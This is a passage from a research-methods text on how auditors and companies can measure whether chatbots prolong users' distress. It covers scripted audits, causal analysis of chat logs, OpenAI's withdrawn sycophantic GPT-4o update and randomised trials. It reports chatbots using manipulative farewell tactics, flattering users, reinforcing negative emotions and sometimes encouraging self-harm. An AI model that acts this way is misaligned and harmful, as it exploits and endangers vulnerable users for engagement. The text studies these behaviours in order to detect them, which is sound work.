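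Before collecting replies, the auditor needs to decide what to count. Coders could record whether a reply lets the user leave, suggests a practical step, checks that she is safe, reopens the painful subject, or uses one of the farewell tactics. They should not count every question, because some questions help. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) codes each reply together with the message it answers. That context matters because "Do you want to tell me more?" is reasonable after a user first mentions a problem but less so after she has said good night. The auditor should analyze scripts that hint at suicide separately, since keeping that user in the conversation may be right.

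The coders should not know which chatbot or version wrote a reply, or what result the auditor expects. They can't be fully blind to the user's distress, because they need to read her message and the chatbot will often mention her feelings. Two people should code a sample independently to check that the categories are clear. A language model could code the rest if its codes match theirs closely enough on both distressed and calm scripts.

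Suppose the outcome is the share of replies that reopen the painful subject after the user says she is going to bed:

| Version | Calm script | Distressed script | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Newer | 20% | 32% | 12 points |

The gap has grown by 10 points, so the newer version has become more likely to reopen the subject specifically when the user is upset. As in the matched-pair test of reward models, the auditor should report both figures and the gap, because a version that reopened the subject more often with everyone could also harm distressed users.

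To have an 80% chance of detecting a change like this at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 560 replies in each of the four cells. With 200 per cell, the number De Freitas and colleagues collected from each app, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points either way. The replies should also come from many scripts, because 560 replies to one script would show only how the chatbot responds to that wording. Sending 100 scripts six times each would show whether the pattern holds across different problems.

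The auditor should test both versions over the same days, in random order and through the same interface. An older version may be available only through the API, which often lacks the consumer app's instructions and memory. Comparing it with the newer version in the app would mix the effect of the update with the effect of the app. Testing the newer version in the app is also sensible, with a fresh account and one with some history, because that is what people use.

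The auditor should also confirm that the audit can detect the behaviour. One way is to tell an openly available model to keep upset users talking about their problems and then run the same scripts on it.

### Why outsiders can't tell what caused the behaviour

Even a large, repeatable difference between a chatbot's replies to calm and distressed scripts would not show that training on user signals caused it. Most products give the model standing instructions that users don't see, called a system prompt, and companion apps add a persona, such as a jealous girlfriend. An instruction to end every reply with a question, or a persona that hates being alone, could produce the same replies as training that rewards continued conversation. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewell tactics came from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

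The results from De Freitas and colleagues show that it would be risky to guess an app's behavior from how its replies are selected. Chai has described selecting replies that a reward model predicts users will answer, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five companion apps in which they appeared. Flourish had none, which De Freitas and colleagues suggest is due to its focus on well-being. But Flourish may also use a different model and different prompts, so its result shows that an app can avoid these tactics, but not which difference explains it.

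An outsider can sometimes narrow down why a chatbot reopens painful subjects. If it does so in the app but not through the API, the most likely explanation is the app's instructions or persona. If it still does so without a system prompt, the habit is probably in the model's weights, but that doesn't show that the model learned it from user signals. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot also can't check their guesses against a known answer, as researchers could in the auditing games described earlier, where they had implanted the behaviour.

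Comparing versions helps show when a change happened, but an update may alter the training data, the rewards and the system prompt together. If the gap between calm and distressed users widened in a particular release, an auditor can ask the company which of these it changed. The company could then rerun the scripts with the old system prompt and, if the gap remained, rerun them on a twin model trained without the user signal.

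## Causal estimates from conversation logs

A scripted audit records what a chatbot writes, but not what happens to a real person who reads it. Conversation logs contain both the chatbot's replies and what users write back, often for millions of users, so researchers can use them to study whether distress lasts longer after some kinds of reply. But a chatbot replies differently to people in different states, and those people's distress would have lasted for different lengths of time whatever it wrote.

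### Which messages appear in long conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. A language model checked 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed romantic interest or the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers then ran a separate regression for each feature:

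log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the feature, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

The rest of the conversation is an estimated e^β₁ times as long after a message with the feature as after one without it. This ratio was more than two for romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot.

None of the 28 features covers ordinary distress, such as sadness or worry. The closest are loneliness, which appeared in 3,534 user messages, and suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, which two of the researchers confirmed in 69 messages. Within three messages of a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These percentages don't measure how long anyone's distress lasted. Only three participants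 sent five or more suicidal messages, so the logs provide little evidence about how such messages affect the length of a conversation.

The sample limits the conclusions that any of these results can support. Moore and colleagues excluded chat histories without signs of delusion, and every participant reported harm, so they could not compare harmed users with unharmed ones. Two participants also supplied nearly half of the messages.

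Another problem is that the regression adjusts for the fraction of the conversation completed. If a conversation has L messages and a fraction f of them have passed, L × (1 − f) remain. Among messages at the same f, those with more messages remaining therefore come from longer conversations. Suppose one conversation has 100 messages and no romance, and another has 200 messages with romance throughout. Halfway through, 50 messages remain in the first and 100 in the second, a ratio of two. The ratio would be the same whether romance prolonged the second conversation or the user had planned an evening of role-play from the start.

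Romance may well keep people talking, but the regression result could also reflect long conversations giving people more time to become romantic. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research that can establish causes.

### How severity can create a false effect

Confounding can make one kind of reply look much more harmful than another even if neither affects the user. Suppose 400 people write to a chatbot in a severe crisis and 600 with a milder problem. The chatbot dwells on the problem with 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. An hour later, 70% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones are still upset, whichever reply they received. Overall, 59% of the users whose problem the chatbot dwelt on are still upset, compared with 36% of the rest.

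| Users | Dwelling reply: still upset | Other reply: still upset |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 224 of 320 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Mild | 36 of 120 (30%) | 144 of 480 (30%) |
| All | 260 of 440 (59%) | 200 of 560 (36%) |

The dwelling reply has no effect on the chance that a user remains upset. It seems to raise that chance by 23 percentage points because most of the people who received it were in a severe crisis.

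An analyst who knows how severe each case is can correct for this by calculating the outcome for each reply as if everyone had received it:

Σ P(still upset | reply, severity) × P(severity), summed over the levels of severity.

For both replies this gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so the difference disappears.

In practice, the analyst has only a severity label based on the conversation. Suppose the label is right for 80% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. Adjusting for it reduces the apparent effect from 23 points to 17, which removes only about a quarter of the bias. The rest remains because each labelled group still mixes severe and mild cases, and the severe ones are more likely to have received the dwelling reply.

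Confounding can also hide the harm done by replies that dwell on a user's distress. If a developer has trained a chatbot to be especially practical with people in severe crises, those replies will go mostly to people who would soon have felt better anyway.

### Comparing crisis counsellors

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) describes a way to reduce this bias without measuring severity. The study looked at Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress. It estimated what would happen if the service gave a conversation to a different counsellor, rather than the effect of a particular reply.

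Their method distinguishes a counsellor's tendency, such as usually writing long messages, from the circumstances of a conversation, such as how serious the texter's crisis is. If counsellors J and K have tendencies τ_J and τ_K, the allocation effect is

D(τ_J, τ_K) = E[Y | τ_J] − E[Y | τ_K],

where Y is the outcome and E its expected value. This is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the service gave a conversation to J instead of K.

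J's and K's past results can't be compared directly, because they may have spoken to different kinds of people. Suppose texters rate 90% of J's conversations and 80% of K's as helpful. If K would have achieved 87% with J's texters, only 3 of the 10 points come from the counsellors' tendencies, and the other 7 come from the circumstances. At Crisis Text Line, 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m., so counsellors who worked nights would look better at closing conversations.

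Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors within the same shift. Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns texters to them almost at random. The comparison therefore balances even circumstances that nobody recorded, such as a texter's state of mind.

A different bias arises because counsellors respond to the people they talk to. They say "you're welcome" mostly after someone has thanked them, so the phrase will be common in successful conversations without having caused the success. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each counsellor's conversations into two sets and measured behaviour in one and outcomes in the other, so that grateful texters in the first set couldn't improve the outcomes measured in the second.

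They applied both corrections to 4,861 counsellors, using the first 80 conversations of each. Before correction, counsellors who had longer conversations also closed more of them properly. But a conversation that the texter abandons is usually short, so length partly measured the outcome itself. The correlation shrank greatly when they split the conversations, and it was no longer statistically significant after they also compared counsellors within shifts. The apparent benefit of a positive tone also came largely from circumstances, perhaps because it is easier to sound positive with texters who are easier to help. Counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose wording was more similar to the texter's, still tended to get better ratings.

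The remaining effects were modest. For pairs of counsellors who worked the same shift, a model using their earlier behaviour correctly predicted which would get the better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It correctly predicted which would be better at closing conversations properly only 50.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then simulated giving all of a shift's conversations to the quarter of counsellors with the best predicted ratings. Ratings improved in 74% of shifts, though the simulation assumed that these counsellors could handle the extra work.

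Neither outcome measures how long people stayed upset. Texters rated only 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Assignment within shifts was not perfectly random, because the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thinking. Zhang and colleagues caution that telling counsellors to write more might not help, since long messages could be a sign of some other skill, such as eloquence.

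### Looking back and moving forward

*Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020), another study of Crisis Text Line, examined a behaviour closer to dwelling on a problem. It scored whether counsellors' messages looked back at what the texter had said or moved the conversation forward. The score for a phrase compares the variety of messages before it with the variety after it. "Sounds frustrating" follows a narrow range of messages, mostly complaints, but many kinds of message can follow it, so it counts as looking back. Asking whether someone has "confided to anyone" can follow many kinds of message, but the answers are mostly about friends and family, so it counts as moving forward.

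Counsellors referred back to what the texter had said more in conversations that texters rated as helpful. In the longest conversations, they were less inclined either to do this or to move the conversation forward. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that people may return to a concern if the counsellor hasn't properly addressed it. The service's training material also warns that some texters ruminate and make no progress.

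Researchers therefore shouldn't count every reply that reflects a user's feelings as dwelling, because too little acknowledgement could also prolong a conversation. The findings are still correlations. They held when the study's researchers compared counsellors instead of individual conversations, but the researchers leave causal effects to future work.

### Model versions instead of counsellors

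A chatbot company could compare model versions in much the same way. For each version, it would measure the share of replies to upset users that dwell on the problem, and then how long distress lasts among other users of that version. The company should split the data by user instead of by conversation, because the same person may return with the same problem.

Splitting the data would matter less than it did for the counsellors. A counsellor with only 80 conversations could get an unusually difficult group of texters by chance, but if two chatbot versions each handled a million randomly assigned users, the two groups of users would have almost the same mix of problems.

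But users often aren't assigned a model at random. Some choose their model, and others get a particular one because of their subscription. The company would need to find groups within which its system chose the version at random, perhaps users in the same country, on the same plan and on the same day. These groups would serve the same purpose as the counsellors' shifts.

A company has far fewer chatbot versions than Crisis Text Line has counsellors, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in users' distress to dwelling. Suppose a company has four versions, and ranking them by how much they dwell gives the same order as ranking them by how long users stay upset. Four versions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Collecting more conversations would make the measurements of each version more accurate, but it wouldn't make a chance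 match less likely. The version that dwells most might also be the coldest or least accurate, and either of those could be what keeps users upset.

If the company assigns users at random, two versions are still enough to estimate how much longer distress lasts with one than with the other. That difference would be the prolongation effect of the whole version. Showing that dwelling was responsible would take many versions or a separate experiment that changes only dwelling. Companion apps have thousands of characters that could serve as versions, but users choose their characters, and lonely people may choose different ones from people looking for fun.

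### When distress is both a cause and a result

Estimating the effect of a series of replies is harder, because each reply may respond to the user's distress and also change it. Adjusting for distress in the usual way can then remove part of that effect from the estimate.

Suppose 4,000 upset users each receive two replies from a chatbot that chooses between dwelling and resolving replies. It chooses the first by the equivalent of a coin toss. A dwelling reply leaves 80% of users upset and a resolving one leaves 50% upset. The chatbot then dwells again with 75% of the users who are still upset and with 25% of those who are calm. After the second reply, the chance of ending upset is:

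| State before the second reply | If the second reply dwells | If the second reply resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Upset | 80% | 50% |
| Calm | 20% | 10% |

In the log, 75% of users who received two dwelling replies end upset, compared with 20% of those who received two resolving replies. This 55-point gap is too large an estimate of the effect of dwelling, because the chatbot was more likely to dwell a second time with users who were still upset. Among users who were in the same state before the second reply, the gap is 30 points for upset users and 10 for calm ones, or 23 on average. This average is too small, because it leaves out the first reply's effect on whether users were still upset.

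The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced, handles both problems. Let A₁ and A₂ be the replies, L the user's state between them, and Y the state at the end. The probability of ending upset if everyone received replies a₁ and a₂ is

Σ P(Y = upset | a₁, L, a₂) × P(L | a₁), summed over the possible states L.

With two dwelling replies, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With two resolving replies, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%. The true effect is therefore 38 percentage points. In a longer conversation, the sum covers every possible sequence of states. Analysts usually estimate this sum by modelling how users' distress changes after each reply and simulating many conversations, so errors in the model can accumulate from turn to turn.

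Marginal structural models reach the same answer by weighting users instead. Each user gets the weight

w = 1 / [P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁, L)],

where the probabilities are those of the replies the user actually received. Users who received an unlikely reply count for more, because they stand in for similar users who didn't receive it. In the example, 1,200 users were still upset after a dwelling reply and received another, and 100 were calm and received another. Dividing these numbers by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 1,600 and 400, which restores the 80–20 split that the first reply produced. (The probability of the first reply is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the percentage.) In this weighted group, 68% end upset, as the g-formula predicts.

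For longer conversations, the analyst can use the weights to fit a simple model of the outcome, such as

log-odds(ending upset) = β₀ + β₁ × (number of dwelling replies).

β₁ is the effect of one more dwelling reply, assuming each has the same effect wherever it occurs. The weights can become very large. A conversation with 20 replies, each with a probability of 0.5, would have a weight of about a million. Analysts therefore often use stabilised weights, which multiply each factor by the probability of the reply given only the earlier replies.

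Both methods assume that the data include everything that influences both the replies and later distress. They also assume each kind of reply had some chance of occurring in every situation, and that "dwelling" means much the same thing each time. The g-formula also needs a good model of how distress changes, while the weights need accurate probabilities for the replies. Analysts must also account for users who leave, since this censoring can bias either method.

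*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled influence in both directions, although it examined delusions and used a different method. It used almost the same set of messages as Moore's team, and tested whether the chatbot's past messages helped predict whether the user's next message would be delusional, after accounting for the user's own past messages. Economists call this Granger causality.

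Including the chatbot's influence on the user greatly improved the statistical model's fit. Delusional messages from users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and became the larger effect after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, taking about 2.5 turns to fall by half. If distress followed a similar pattern, a chatbot that started dwelling on a problem might continue even after the user tried to move on.

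Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that Granger causality does not prove causation, because something unmeasured could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a worsening episode of mania could make the user's messages more delusional over time, while the chatbot's replies only reflect early signs of the episode. The labelling could also create some of the apparent influence. The model that labelled each message saw the previous three, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

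### Using the chatbot's own probabilities

Analysts studying human counsellors can only estimate how likely each reply was, but a chatbot company can calculate it. A language model usually writes by drawing one token at a time, a word or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. The probability of a whole reply *a* to input *x* is the product

π(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) × p(a₂ | x, a₁) × p(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) × …,

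where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens.

The randomness in how a chatbot picks its replies can solve the problem of hidden severity. A user's crisis can influence the reply only through the model's input, which includes the conversation, the system prompt and anything the app remembers about the user. For any given input, chance alone determines which of the possible replies the user receives. If a company has recorded the full input and the probability of each possible reply, its logs are therefore close to a randomised experiment.

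The company could use these data to estimate how users would respond to a new model before releasing it. If Y is 1 when the user is still upset an hour later and 0 otherwise, the estimated share still upset under the new model is the average of

[π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × Y

across the logged conversations. This is called inverse propensity weighting, a form of off-policy estimation. Suppose the old model dwells in 20% of its replies and the new one would do so in 40%. If 60% of users are still upset after a dwelling reply and 40% after any other, the dwelling replies get a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. The estimate is 0.2 × 2 × 60% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 40% = 48%, compared with 44% under the old model.

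Importance weighting works well when replies are sorted into two kinds, but badly when each exact text is weighted separately. If the new model gives each token in a 100-token reply a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the reply's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few conversations can then largely determine the result. A common measure of the useful sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a conversation's weight. If 999 conversations have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 900, the useful sample size is only about 1.2. The old model must also have had some chance of writing any reply the new model might write, which isn't the case if the company set the old model to always choose the most likely token.

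A more practical method is to group replies by type. The company could give the old model the same logged input 100 times and label the replies. If 30 of them dwell on the problem, the probability of a dwelling reply to that input is about 0.3. Users who received a dwelling reply get a weight of 1/0.3, and users who received another kind get 1/0.7. Comparing the weighted groups estimates the effect of receiving one of the model's dwelling replies instead of one of its others.

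That effect may not come from dwelling itself, because if the model's dwelling replies are also longer or warmer, the comparison includes the effect of those differences. The company also has to repeat the whole process that produced the original reply. If a reward model chose the best of four candidates, for example, the probability that the language model would write a reply differs from the probability that the user would see it.

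Probabilities calculated from conversation transcripts could be wrong if the transcripts omit part of the model's input. SPIRALS, a Stanford group that studies psychological harm from chatbots, gave several models the histories of harmful conversations and recorded how the models continued them. GPT-4o produced much less of the harmful behaviour than appeared in the original transcripts, although it had written most of them. Because the researchers had selected harmful conversations, even an ordinary rerun would be expected to look milder. They suggest that missing system prompts, memories from other conversations and differences between versions of GPT-4o may also have contributed.

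Rerunning a conversation also can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. Researchers still need the outcomes of the replies that users received. To evaluate several replies in a row, they must multiply the replies' weights, which makes the estimate less reliable.

### Rollouts, sudden changes and rollbacks

Changes to a product can also create similar groups of users who receive different versions. These natural experiments don't require the company to have recorded probabilities.

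If a company releases an update in one country before another, an analyst can compare how distress changes in the two places. Suppose the update reaches Canada first. The share of upset users who are still upset an hour later rises from 40% to 46% in Canada, and from 41% to 43% in Australia, which still has the old version. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(46 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 4 percentage points.

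This comparison assumes that the share would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the update. Several weeks of earlier data can show whether the share usually rises and falls together in the two countries, but not whether something else, such as school exams, happened in one of them that week.

The comparison becomes harder after Australia gets the update too. Suppose the update's effect in Canada then grows from 4 points to 8. An analyst who compares Australia with Canada will underestimate the effect in Australia by 4 points. The safest comparison at each stage is with users who don't yet have the update.

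When a company switches everyone to a new model at once, comparing users before and after the switch can be misleading, because a warmer model might lead more distressed people to confide in it. It would be better to study people who were already upset when the switch happened. The new model can't have influenced who was in this group, so the analyst can compare how long they stayed upset with how long similar groups did at the same hour in earlier weeks. News coverage or another change to the app could still affect the result.

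A rollback provides a further test. If distress lasts longer after an update and returns to its earlier duration when the company withdraws the update, a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the change. OpenAI's logs from around its withdrawn GPT-4o update could support this analysis. But complaints often prompt a rollback, and publicity about the complaints may change who uses the chatbot and what they tell it. The update's effects may also persist after the rollback, for example if users developed a habit of going over their problems late at night.

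Each of these methods estimates how the whole update affected real users but, like an outside audit, can't show which part of the update was responsible.

Published studies of chatbot logs have had little of the data these methods need. Of the conversations Moore and colleagues collected, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, and they say this was too little data to establish differences between the two. The conversations also came from only 19 people, all of whom had reported harm, so even with more messages they would be a poor basis for estimating how an update affected other users.

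### Who can obtain the logs

Companies hold the most useful logs because they know which version of the chatbot each user received, what input the model had and how the system chose each reply. They can also link a conversation to the user's later visits and survey answers. Outside researchers could analyse these data without taking copies, for example by sending their code to the company and receiving only the results. Crisis Text Line has shown that controlled access is possible even for very sensitive conversations. It lets researchers apply to use anonymised data, and it gave Zhang and colleagues its complete collection.

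Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers and public health authorities. Such records could reveal warning signs, but they wouldn't be enough to estimate how much longer a chatbot keeps people upset. Researchers would also need a random sample of conversations with distressed users, including those who soon felt better.

Users can also donate their own logs. ChatGPT's official export includes the time of each message and the model that wrote it, so donated histories could help researchers compare conversations before and after an update. But some of Moore's participants sent PDFs or other documents that didn't identify the model. Even a full export doesn't include the probabilities of the replies users received.

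SPIRALS invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to donate their transcripts. This is a sensible way to find rare cases, but a study of prolonged distress would need to recruit people whether or not they thought a chatbot had harmed them. Researchers could also ask participants how they felt after their conversations, which the logs can't show.

Public collections are easier to obtain but less suitable. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and who may therefore have been less willing to discuss private troubles. LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, assigns anonymous models at random, which removes much of the confounding. But its users see two replies side by side and are often there to test the models, so their conversations are poor evidence of how people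 seek comfort.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets a national regulator require a very large online platform or search engine to give vetted researchers internal data for studying systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. A separate provision covers publicly accessible data, which doesn't include private conversations.

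The Act applies these duties only to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot built into a designated social network may be covered as part of that service, while a small companion app would not be. Whether a popular general assistant is covered depends largely on what the Commission designates. If it designated only the assistant's web search, for example, the company could argue that the rules don't cover an emotional conversation without a search.

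Even a covered company can ask the regulator to change a request that would threaten its security or reveal trade secrets. It might object to sharing system prompts or the probabilities of replies. Researchers could still learn a lot from dated conversations, version numbers and records of how the company assigned users to versions.

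## Randomised trials and follow-up studies with real users

Besides studying its logs, a company can randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot. Random assignment removes the confounding that makes logs hard to interpret, but a randomised test can only detect effects on the outcomes it measures. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o by measuring whether users liked it and came back to it. The results looked good, so OpenAI released the new version, but began withdrawing it three days later.

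### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers built many versions, and the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily and weekly return had by then become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

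OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it felt, which it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. But OpenAI's release process had no formal test for sycophancy and did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed a few people's unease against good test scores and a successful A/B test, and chose to release the model.

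The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

People who got HH probably did like it more and return more often, as the A/B test found. But a harmful change can raise both figures, and testing more users would only have made the company more confident in the result. In the earlier two-state example, the dwelling reply raised the chance of return from 50% to 56% while leaving more people upset. An A/B test of return would have recorded this as an improvement.

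How much the thumbs signal contributed is less certain. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal, so the signal's separate effect remains unknown.

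OpenAI wrote that the update had been "reinforcing negative emotions", as well as validating doubts and fuelling anger. This is close to an admission that the model prolonged distress, but the company published no measurements of how many conversations were affected, how the old and new versions compared, or how long users stayed upset. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

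The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are a serious warning about the product, but they were not confined to the few days when HH was available, and they have no comparison group.

Even the rollback offers a poor comparison, because comparing the withdrawn update with the version that replaced it would miss any fault they shared. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The A/B test may hold better evidence of how the two versions differed, if GG was one of the versions tested.

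### What OpenAI has measured since

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may have helped with flattery, which people tire of. It is less clear that it would help with prolonged distress, because someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that keeps her upset, particularly if she credits it with getting her through a bad time.

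The company also changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with a model's personality, even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH might have stopped its release.

OpenAI's work on distress came later. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less. In October, OpenAI released an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies falling short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists emotional reliance as one of three priorities, alongside suicide and psychosis or mania. The company also added reminders to take breaks and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

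OpenAI's new test for emotional reliance uses a language model to check whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. The test therefore measures how often replies break the policy, but not how they affect users. A reply that encourages a user to see her friends could pass the test and still leave her as upset as before.

OpenAI has also estimated that, in a typical week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused these signs, since some of these people would have been unwell or lonely without a chatbot. But they do suggest how rare a serious effect might be. An A/B test with 100,000 users in each group would include only about 150 people per group who showed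 signs of heightened attachment.

Commercial pressure to bring people back has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. A business goal can influence which version a company chooses, as it did in April, even though it isn't a training reward. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature for adults. Such features may help in an emergency, but they don't measure how long ordinary distress lasts.

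### Trials that change how a chatbot behaves

Researchers who recruit their own participants can ask about mood directly. Phang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a trial with the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

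Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people per mode, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores, but it could easily have missed smaller differences than these.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were already lonely. The trial varied the voice and the topic, not the reward used in training, so even a clear difference between groups would not have shown that a user signal caused it.

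Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer by changing the model's behaviour. They varied how "relationship-seeking" a Llama model was, for example how much it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's friendship. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes such replies more likely when added to the model's internal activity and less likely when subtracted. They set the strength by multiplying the vector by λ, using five values from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

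Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. They conclude that preferences collected in single conversations, which developers often use for training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later.

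Attachment, by contrast, was higher among people who used the relationship-seeking versions. They agreed more strongly that they were sad their conversations had finished for the week, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened during the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so commercial chatbots were not far from the peak.

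Warmer versions slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't exclude serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users became a full standard deviation worse and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.02, which is well inside the interval.

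People who discussed personal matters with the model for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the policy group had improved and the personal group had hardly changed. This suggests that the personal conversations brought no benefit, rather than causing harm. The second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people at random to the month-long study or the single session.

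The trial is the best available evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how people feel about it over weeks. It is weaker evidence on whether a chatbot prolongs distress. Sadness at losing a chatbot is new distress that the chatbot helped create, and the trial did not measure how long people stayed upset about anything else. It also paid participants to turn up each day and limited how long they talked, so they had little freedom to choose when to return or how long to stay, which are the choices a retention signal would act on.

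Other trials compare having a chatbot with not having one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and people spent more time with others in person. Their loneliness was still lower two weeks after they started using AI again.

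Most of Zhao's participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some turned to people for help they would otherwise have got from the chatbot. So a chatbot can apparently make people lonelier just by answering questions they might have asked a colleague, even if it never discusses their feelings. A trial of this kind would measure that effect combined with any effect of prolonged distress, with no way to separate the two.

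A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. In another study it cites, texting daily with a randomly chosen person relieved loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did.

### Why long-term studies of users disagree

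Trials rarely last more than a few weeks, so researchers also follow people who are already using a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between use and well-being.

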